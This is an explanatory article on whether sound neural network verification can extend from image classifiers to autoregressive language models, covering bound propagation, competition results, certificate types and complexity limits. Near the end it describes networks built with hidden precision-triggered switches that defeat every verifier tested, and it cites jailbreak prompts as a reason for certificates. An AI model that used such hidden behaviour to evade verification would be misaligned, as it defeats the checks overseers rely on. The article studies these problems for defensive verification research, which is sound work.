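# Can sound verification extend from image classifiers to autoregressive text generation?

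## How verifiers prove facts about image classifiers

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove what a trained neural network can and cannot output. A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Most of the field developed around image classifiers, networks that take the pixels of a picture and return one label from a fixed list, and an annual competition now tests its tools on thousands of problems. Language models write text piece by piece instead of picking one label. Whether sound proofs can extend to them depends a good deal on how the proofs for image classifiers work and where those proofs lose precision.

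The original concern was adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that change the label a classifier gives it. Attack programs search for these changes, but an attack can fail even when such a change exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight on which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found nothing. An exhaustive search over the same perturbations found a version that the network classifies as a two.

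### What there is to prove

A verifier needs a specification: a set of allowed inputs and a property that every output must have. For an image classifier the usual specification is local robustness. The network $f$ turns an image $x$ into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Take an image $x_0$ with label $t$. The specification says that every input within distance $\epsilon$ keeps the same top class:

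$$f_y(x) - f_t(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every class } y \ne t \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \epsilon.$$

In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, an image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 8/255, which lets each number change independently by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. The allowed inputs therefore fill a box in 3,072 dimensions. Verifying classifiers over such a box is still a standard task in the field. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), which uses GPT-5 to write bounding rules for verifiers, evaluates those rules on it.

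A proof of this statement applies to only one image. Researchers therefore report the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier proves the statement.

The specification holds exactly when, for each rival class $y$, the maximum of $f_y(x) - f_t(x)$ over the box is at most zero. Finding that maximum is hard, but a proof only needs an upper bound on it that is at most zero. A refutation only needs one input in the box where the difference is positive for some rival class. Most of what follows is about how to compute upper bounds quickly while keeping them low enough to prove the specification.

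A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, ignoring rounding errors in computer arithmetic. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete, and it is useless in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a description of the verifier PyRAT by its developers, who claim that it is sound because its bounds always enclose the true outputs, and that it is complete on a large class of networks, where it always reaches a yes or a no eventually.

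That class consists of the networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(y) = \max(y, 0)$. A network with just two ReLUs, small enough to verify by hand, takes a number $x$ and outputs $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The specification is that the output is at most 1 for every $x$ in $[-1, 1]$.

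Anyone who notices that this network computes the absolute value of $x$ needs no further analysis. Real networks have no such simple description, so verifiers have to work from the layers.

### Intervals

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It encloses each number in the network between a lower and an upper limit and carries those limits forward. For a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$, and the rule is

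$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ has the absolute values of the weights as its entries. For a ReLU, which never decreases, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval.

In the small network, $x$ and $-x$ both have centre 0 and radius 1, so both ReLU inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$ and both outputs lie in $[0, 1]$. Adding the outputs gives $[0, 2]$. The upper bound of 2 is true, but the proof fails because the specification requires an upper bound of 1.

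An output of 2 is impossible because it would require $x = 1$ and $-x = 1$ at once. Interval arithmetic allows it because it does not track that both neurons read the same input, and this error recurs at every layer of a deep network. Merging the comparison between two classes into the final layer partly corrects this, since the method then bounds the difference of the two scores directly instead of bounding each score separately, but the error remains in the hidden layers.

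Interval bounds take only about as much computation as running the network twice, so they can be computed at every step of training. Gowal and colleagues added the interval bound to the training objective, which produced networks with weights for which this crude bound is fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, this reduced the verified error rate, the share of test images without a proof of a correct and stable label, from 78.22% to 67.96%. On a downscaled version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the rate was 93.87% at $\epsilon = 1/255$. A classifier that always gives the same label would score 99.9%, so the result is at least not vacuous, the field's word for a true bound that excludes nothing.

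### Straight lines

A better enclosure preserves information about how each number depends on earlier ones. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that bounds each activation function between two straight lines. Such an enclosure is a relaxation, meaning that it replaces the true function with something simpler that contains it.

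Suppose the input $y$ of a ReLU lies somewhere between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from $l$ to zero, then climbs to the point $(u, u)$. The tightest line above it is the chord joining the two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(y) \le \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}.$$

The graph and its chord enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. If $y$ cannot change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no relaxation.

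For both neurons of the small network, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. The chords give

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{-x+1}{2}.$$

Their sum is 1 because the two occurrences of $x$ cancel, so the proof succeeds. This cancellation requires keeping the lines symbolic until the end. Computing the largest value of each line separately gives 1 and 1, which again add up to 2.

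In a deep network, CROWN works from the output towards the input. To bound an output from above, it replaces each last-layer activation with its upper line if the activation's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the replacement until it has a linear function of the pixels. The maximum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre plus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

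*Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 is a tightest lower bound for an undecided ReLU. The choice of slope still affects the result. Suppose we want to show that the small network never outputs a negative number. With slope 1 for the first neuron and slope 0 for the second, the lower bound on the output is $x$, which can be as low as $-1$. With equal slopes, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is enough. *Fastened CROWN* also shows that tighter lines inside the network sometimes produce a looser bound at the end, so no rule can pick the best slopes one neuron at a time. Later verifiers treat the slopes as variables to optimise.

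Even with the best slopes, linear bounds can fail to prove a true claim. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$ on the same range and stays there. But at $x = \tfrac12$ the relaxation allows the first neuron to be as high as $\tfrac34$ while the second is zero. No choice of lines gives an upper bound below $\tfrac34$, so the relaxation cannot prove that the function is at most $\tfrac12$.

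### Case splits and exact solvers

When a bound is too loose, the natural move is to divide the problem. Go back to the absolute-value network and to plain intervals, which gave 2, and cut the input range at 0. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the number $-x$ is never positive, so the second neuron outputs zero. The first outputs at most 1, and the sum is at most 1. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$ the neurons swap roles. Both halves satisfy the specification, so the whole range does. One cut has rescued the weakest method available. (The same cut repairs the linear bound in the other example, which drops from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac12$.)

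Branch-and-bound turns this into an algorithm. It bounds the whole problem and stops if that bound suffices. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting the parts that remain undecided. Splitting the input range works well when the network has few inputs, but an image has thousands, so it is usually better to split on a neuron. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is at least zero, and the other assumes that it is at most zero. In either branch that ReLU is exactly linear and adds no further error. After enough splits every neuron is linear and a linear program can decide each remaining case, which is why branch-and-bound can be complete. It can also take impractically long, because $n$ undecided neurons allow up to $2^n$ cases, so the bounds have to be good enough to close most branches after only a few splits.

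Exact solvers approach the same problem from the other end. Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU, with input $y$ in $[l, u]$ and output $z$, receives a switch $a$ that equals 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le y - l\,(1 - a).$$

The constraints force $z = y$ when $a = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $a = 0$. The absolute-value network has two switches and so four settings, and the largest output over all four is 1. If the switch can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints only require $z$ to lie on or below the chord, which is the top edge of the triangle. The linear relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that switches be whole numbers, and branch-and-bound on neurons restores that requirement one switch at a time.

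The other family of exact methods, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), treats "this neuron is on" as a logical variable and combines logical deduction with linear arithmetic. In the small network, an SMT solver finds that $x > 0$ and $-x > 0$ contradict each other, so the two neurons can never both be strictly on. It records the conflict and never tries that combination again. On large problems, most of the reduction in computation comes from recording conflicts like this one.

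Exact verification can take a long time. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2018 that Reluplex, an early SMT solver for neural networks, could take several hours to verify one example on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.

### How far the tools reach in 2026

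Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and the field's annual competition is the best record of that progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, all run on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, regardless of the number of instances.

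The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 and settled 3,164 instances, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It is a direct successor to CROWN. The α refers to the slopes of the lower bounding lines, which the tool optimises by gradient ascent, and the β to a way of including each branch's assumptions in the linear bounds. Vibecheck was close behind with 2,278.6. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. PyRAT scored 1,813.6, and the SMT-style solver NeuralSAT scored 1,725.5.

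One entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branching helps. It is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and gives up instead of branching if they are too loose. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

Verification is nearly a solved problem for networks as small as those Reluplex was tested on. ACAS Xu is a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. In the original Reluplex experiments, some of its properties took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

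The following table sets ACAS Xu beside six other benchmarks from the competition.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input dimensions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 | image labels | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | image labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | image labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
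| Vision transformers | image labels | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| cGAN | image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| safeNLP | sentence labels | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen took less than half a minute each, and the other three took around eighteen minutes. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A network of any size is easy to verify if the allowed inputs leave nearly all of its neurons decided. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the property harder to prove.

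The best tool can also still fail on ordinary image networks. The competition's organisers describe six recent classifiers that their designers trained specifically to be provable. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about these networks within 1,000 seconds each.

The two vision transformers use the same basic architecture as language models, but they are small, with about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification easier, and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. They label between 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Although each pixel value can change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 instances in the 100 seconds allowed for each, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. These figures somewhat understate the verifiers'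 performance, because the benchmark leaves out every instance that basic CROWN proves easily. The main obstacle is attention, the operation that lets one part of the input weigh the others, which is much harder to bound tightly than a ReLU.

The official results list a higher number than 123, crediting a tool called ACT with all 200 instances, each in under 1.5 seconds. I would not rely on that result.

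The organisers can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, and this benchmark's designers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. On a different benchmark, 8 of 72 properties were false, and ACT received penalties on 7 of those 8. The safer figure is 123 until someone reproduces ACT's transformer proofs.

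Only one benchmark in the main track, safeNLP, concerns language. A large pretrained model first converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A tiny classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the embedding into one of two classes, for instance whether or not the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The verifier checks only the classifier. The benchmark's designers rephrase a sentence in many ways, embed all the versions, and compute the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings. The specification requires the classifier to give the same label throughout the box. Ladner and colleagues report that the two leading tools settled every instance, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers the rephrasings used to build the box, but a new rephrasing may fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box and need not correspond to any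 sentence.

The cGAN benchmark comes closest to verifying a generator. Its network generates camera images of a road with a vehicle ahead. The network takes one number for the desired distance to the vehicle and four random numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the whole picture in a single pass. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The specification confines the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The two leading tools each settled 20 of the 21 instances, 8 of them with proofs, so generation itself is no barrier to verification. But the specification doesn't constrain the picture directly. A proof shows only that the two networks agree about the distance, so it can hold even if the second network misjudges the picture and the distance shown is wrong.

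### How a language model produces its output

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and a vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score $s_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

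$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_w e^{s_w}}.$$

This is the next-token distribution. Up to here the model is a classifier with an unusually long list of labels.

A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The process is called autoregressive generation because each choice depends on the prompt and all the tokens already produced. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the response is a fixed function of the prompt. Sampling draws the token at random from the distribution, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened it, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses.

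For a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the response under sampling is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.4. The most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". Greedy decoding chooses "Yes" and produces a response with probability 0.30, but the best response starting with "No" has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable response, and finding it may require exploring branches that start with a less probable token. The number of branches grows quickly with length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of length 20.

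## What a sound or complete certificate would claim about a text generator

A proof about an image classifier nearly always shows that the label stays fixed over a box of inputs. Text generators have no such standard specification. The proof behind a "certified language model" could cover one token or whole responses, for one prompt or for every possible prompt. Some of these claims are only slightly harder to state and prove than the image version, and one is impossible to settle in general.

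### Claims a certificate could make

Write $g(x)$ for the token that greedy decoding picks after the text $x$, and $G(x)$ for the whole greedy response. Let $X$ be a set of allowed prompts, for example every version of a question that results from replacing words with listed synonyms. The claim closest to image robustness is that the next token is the same for all of them:

$$g(x) = t \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

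This is the earlier specification with tokens in place of labels. It requires more comparisons, since $t$ has to score higher than every other token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A single prompt in $X$ that produces a different next token refutes it. If $X$ is finite, running the model on every prompt in it is both sound and complete, so completeness is achievable in principle, but slow. A 20-word question with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

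Users read responses, so the next claim covers the whole greedy response:

$$G(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A prompt that leads to any other response refutes this claim, even if the only difference is "start" where $y$ has "begin". Most people need a looser claim, which relies on an oracle, a fixed, decidable test $\Phi$ on finished responses. The looser claim is that $\Phi(G(x)) = 1$ for every $x$ in $X$. One prompt in $X$ whose response fails the test refutes it. If $X$ is finite and every response ends, running every prompt also shows whether the claim is true.

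Under sampling, one prompt has many possible responses, and the claim becomes a bound on a probability. Let $B$ be the set of responses that the oracle rejects. For a single prompt $x_0$ the claim is

$$P(B \mid x_0) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x_0) \le p.$$

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) caps the length of responses and seeks to show that the total probability of bad ones is at most $p$. Refuting this bound requires a set of bad responses whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, so finding one bad response is not enough in itself. Because length is capped, a program could in principle list every response and compute the sum exactly. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which searches over responses by branch-and-bound, defines a more modest goal, completeness up to a tolerance $\epsilon$. The method must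 settle every sequence with a probability above $\epsilon$ but may leave the others open. The open sequences can still have a large total probability, because a great many of them can each fall just below the tolerance.

Someone who worries about jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, wants the same bound for every prompt:

$$P(B \mid x) \le p \quad \text{for every finite sequence of tokens } x.$$

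A refutation is now one prompt together with enough bad responses to it, so a complete method has to search over both prompts and responses. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) starts with a smaller claim, an atomic certificate, which guarantees for a single response $y$ that $P(y \mid x) \le \epsilon_y$ for every prompt $x$. Adding up these bounds over all of $B$ would give the full claim, but $B$ grows exponentially with response length and nobody has an exact description of it. The paper's method, VALID, therefore aims at a domain certificate, which bounds the probability of the most likely forbidden response instead of the total. The total can be much larger, since a million forbidden responses with a probability of $10^{-9}$ each add up to one in a thousand.

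The last claim drops the length cap. If $B_n$ contains the bad responses with exactly $n$ tokens, it reads

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} P(B_n \mid x) \le p.$$

Without a length cap, generation may never end. Suppose a model gives the end token a probability of 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance that it never stops is $\frac34 \cdot \frac89 \cdot \frac{15}{16} \cdots = \frac12$, so half of the probability belongs to no finished response that the oracle could test. Wadhwa and colleagues assume that generation ends with probability one, which a length cap guarantees. Even under that assumption, a method that computes ever tighter bounds will never settle a case in which the true probability equals $p$ exactly.

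Some useful claims concern how the text unfolds rather than its final form. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. It states properties in a logic of probability and time, which can express claims such as that a warning appears before the first instruction with probability at least 0.9.

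### Chaining proofs for greedy decoding

For greedy decoding, a proof about whole responses reduces to proofs about single tokens. Take a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ whose last token is the end token, and suppose that a sound verifier proves, for each $t$ from 1 to $T$,

$$g(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Then $G(x) = y$ for every $x$ in $X$. For any prompt $x$ in $X$, the model writes $y_1$ first, by the statement for $t = 1$. If it has written $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, its next input is $x$ followed by exactly those tokens. The statement for $t$ covers that input, so the model writes $y_t$ next. By induction, it writes all of $y$ and stops.

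Conversely, if every prompt in $X$ leads to $y$, all $T$ statements are true, so a complete verifier for single tokens gives a complete verifier for greedy responses. A counterexample at any step is also a counterexample to the whole claim, because if the model does not continue $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ with $y_t$ after some prompt, that prompt cannot lead to $y$.

Error in the verifier's bounds does not accumulate from token to token, because at each step the network receives only the chosen token, not the intervals for its scores. If the verifier had to feed those intervals back in, they would tend to widen at every step. Once it has proved that $y_t$ scores higher than every other token for all prompts in $X$, the next input contains exactly $y_t$, however small the margin. The prompt remains uncertain, so every step needs its own proof over the whole of $X$, but each proof carries bounds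 through the same fixed number of layers, even at the hundredth token.

A single uncertified step breaks the chain, though. If the verifier succeeds at 99% of steps and the steps are independent, the chance that it succeeds at all 100 steps of a response is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Raising that chance to 90% would require a success rate of 99.9% per step. Real failures need not be independent. At a 99% success rate, the share of 100-step responses that get a proof could range from 0%, if no two failures fall on the same response, to 99%, if all the failures fall on the same responses.

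When a step fails, the verifier can continue from each of the few tokens it could not rule out. Let $X_s$ be the prompts in $X$ whose greedy response begins with the text $s$. The verifier bounds the scores over $X_s$, keeps every token $v$ that might score highest for some prompt, and repeats this for $s$ followed by $v$. The resulting tree contains every possible greedy response. If the oracle accepts all the finished branches, then $\Phi(G(x)) = 1$ for every $x$ in $X$. The amount of computation depends on how often the tree forks. Five two-way forks along each path produce 32 branches, and 32 such forks produce about 4.3 billion.

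If $X_s$ is hard to describe exactly, a verifier can use all of $X$ instead, which is sound but loose. Suppose one prompt leads to "Yes" and another to "No". With all of $X$, the "Yes" branch also includes whatever the model would write after "Yes" for the second prompt, although it never answers that prompt with "Yes". Interval arithmetic also included impossible cases in the absolute-value network. With exact sets, a finite $X$ never produces more branches than it has prompts.

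### Why sampling needs probabilities

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so in exact arithmetic a model can produce any string of tokens up to the length limit in response to any prompt, including those the oracle rejects. The claim that a model cannot produce a bad response is therefore false for any specification that rejects anything, and a true claim can only bound the probability. An absolute claim can hold under some sampling rules, such as top-$k$ sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens and gives the rest a probability of exactly zero.

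The loss at each step now does add up. Suppose that, after any acceptable beginning, the next token keeps the text acceptable with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For a response of at most $T$ tokens this gives

$$P(B \mid x) \le 1 - (1 - \delta)^T \le T\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 tokens, the upper bound on the probability of a bad response is 0.63, which is valid but nearly useless. Lowering the bound to 0.001 requires a $\delta$ of about $10^{-5}$.

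This argument works only if a text can be acceptable before it is finished. Nazeri and colleagues meet this condition by requiring that a harmful beginning stay harmful whatever follows. That requirement suits a leaked password, but not a response that opens with a dangerous myth and corrects it in the second sentence, or one that has to be valid program code, since half a program is usually not valid.

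A certificate also applies only to the decoding rule it was proved for, so a proof about greedy decoding is no evidence about sampling. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, a refusal with probability 0.6 and a harmful answer with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding never produces the harmful answer, but ordinary sampling produces it 40% of the time, and sampling at temperature 0.5 produces it 31% of the time.

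Image verifiers can prove facts about a huge set of images at once because the classifier's scores vary continuously over the set, so a few linear functions bound them everywhere. A CIFAR-10 box with $\epsilon = 8/255$, for example, contains up to $10^{3780}$ different digital images, since each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far fewer sequences of length 32, about $10^{150}$, though still too many for any program to list. The main obstacle to verifying a text generator is that responses have no comparable geometry. Two texts that differ in one token can have very different probabilities, and computing each probability takes a separate run of the model.

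### What complexity theory rules out

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study how hard verification is in the worst case for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They consider encoders, which read a text and accept or reject it without generating anything. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. This is closely related to the next-token claim when $X$ contains every possible text, because proving that no prompt triggers a particular output means proving that no text satisfies a condition on the network.

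The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such transformer. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which square tiles may only lie next to tiles that match them. A text lists the tiles of an arrangement row by row, attention heads look up each tile's neighbours, and the transformer accepts only if everything matches. No algorithm can decide in general whether a matching arrangement exists. The construction needs position numbers that grow without limit and hard attention, which looks only at the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

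The problem becomes decidable once the text has a maximum length. It is NP-complete if one measures running time against the maximum length itself, and NEXPTIME-complete, exponentially harder, if one measures it against the number of digits in that length. If each value has a fixed number of bits and the position codes repeat periodically, as they often do in practice, the problem lies in NEXPTIME even for texts of any length. This is because the network can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so one can cut pieces out of a very long accepted text until it is at most exponentially long, and the network will still accept it. With a fixed number of bits but arbitrary position codes, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so long running times are unavoidable in the worst case.

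Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their hardness results hold for softmax. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) cites a 2026 follow-up that proves undecidability for softmax attention with finite but unbounded precision. The 2025 paper itself proves a stronger lower bound for fixed precision. Deciding whether a transformer accepts no text (emptiness), or whether two transformers accept the same texts (equivalence), is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. In the paper's model, each position attends to exactly one other position. Emptiness stays just as hard when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model.

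The proof builds a small transformer that accepts only enormously long texts. Each entry in such a text starts with a binary counter, as in 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111b#. Attention fetches the previous entry, and a few logical operations check that the counter has gone up by one, so a text with an $n$-bit counter must have $2^n$ entries. Many such texts can be written one after another as the rows of a table. The entry directly above the current one is then the most recent earlier entry with the same counter value, and attention can find that too.

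The transformer can therefore check horizontal and vertical neighbours in a tiling puzzle whose rows are $2^n$ tiles wide. Such a puzzle can encode the run of a computer with about $2^n$ memory cells, one step per row. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a computer that counts up to the largest number its memory can hold, so the shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ rows, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in $n$. For $n = 10$ that is about $10^{308}$ rows, so a search that tries short texts first will never find the counterexample.

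Running a transformer on one given text is easier than verifying a claim about all texts. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that constant-depth circuits can do everything a transformer does in a single pass, if the number of bits of precision grows logarithmically with the length of the input. That result does not apply when the model reads its own output, as it does during generation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that idealised transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. A complete verifier for such generators could decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do. So no complete method exists for claims about responses of unlimited length, at least for this idealised model.

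Real models round their numbers, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that finite-precision transformers are not Turing-complete. Many models also use only the last $C$ tokens. With fixed arithmetic and greedy decoding, such a model either stops within $|V|^C$ steps, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, or returns to an earlier window and repeats itself forever. This makes even the unlimited claim decidable, though for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 100,000 tokens, $|V|^C$ has about 470,000 digits.

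Sampling adds another difficulty. Suppose a model writes $n$ random bits and an oracle rejects them if they solve a certain logical puzzle. The probability of a rejected response is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. Computing it exactly requires counting all the solutions, which is believed to be harder than finding one.

These worst-case results do not show that verification fails in practice. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet α,β-CROWN settled nearly all of the instances in the 2026 competition. With a cap on text length, satisfiability for transformers belongs to the same complexity class. The worst cases are networks designed to count and to check tilings. Whether training ever produces such networks is an open question, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They also observe that verifiers have made substantial progress on feed-forward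 networks, while transformers remain largely out of reach. Worst-case complexity cannot explain that difference if both problems are NP-complete. Looser bounds on transformers are a more likely explanation.

### The network in the proof and the program that runs

So far the model has been a single mathematical function. The program that answers users rounds every intermediate result, and its output then depends on the order of the operations. In double-precision arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes out as 0 from left to right, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ comes out as 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to separate two meanings of soundness. Ordinary verifiers prove that $f(x) \ge 0$ for every allowed $x$, where $f$ is the network in real-number arithmetic. For a deployed network one would need

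$$z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } x \text{ and every } z \in r(x; \mathcal{E}),$$

where $r(x; \mathcal{E})$ contains every output that the program can return in its environment $\mathcal{E}$, including the hardware, the number format and the possible orders of addition.

The first statement does not imply the second. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that react to the precision or order of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, but these attacks show that rounding can affect more than the last few digits.

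The organisers of the verification competition face the same gap when they judge counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by at most $10^{-4}$ still earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. They acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

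For language models the gap is easy to observe. In theory, greedy decoding is a fixed function of the prompt, but servers process many users' prompts together in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the software splits up long sums, which changes the rounding. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a standard serving program 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

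Batching rarely changes any single token. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that it changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 320 steps in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit number format), at 45 in the more precise float16, and at none in 32-bit arithmetic. In a separate float16 run, all 62 changes came at steps where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. These rare changes add up over a long response, much as uncertified steps do in a chain. On a set of maths problems, 53.8% of responses differed somewhere between the two settings.

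A certificate for greedy decoding can allow for rounding by proving a margin. If no deployed score ever differs from its real-number value by more than $\eta$, then a proven gap of more than $2\eta$ between the top two scores guarantees that the program picks the same token. The hard part is finding a valid $\eta$ that is small enough to be useful. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how much batching shifts the gap between the top two scores in bfloat16, and found a shift of at most 0.375 in 99.9% of steps. This doesn't establish a bound, because the shift would exceed 0.375 about once in a 1,000-token response, and because the measurement compares two deployed runs with each other rather than with the real-number network.

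The alternative is to make the program deterministic and verify that program. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 completions were identical. With a fixed order, the verifier still has to bound the rounded computation rather than the ideal one in exact arithmetic.

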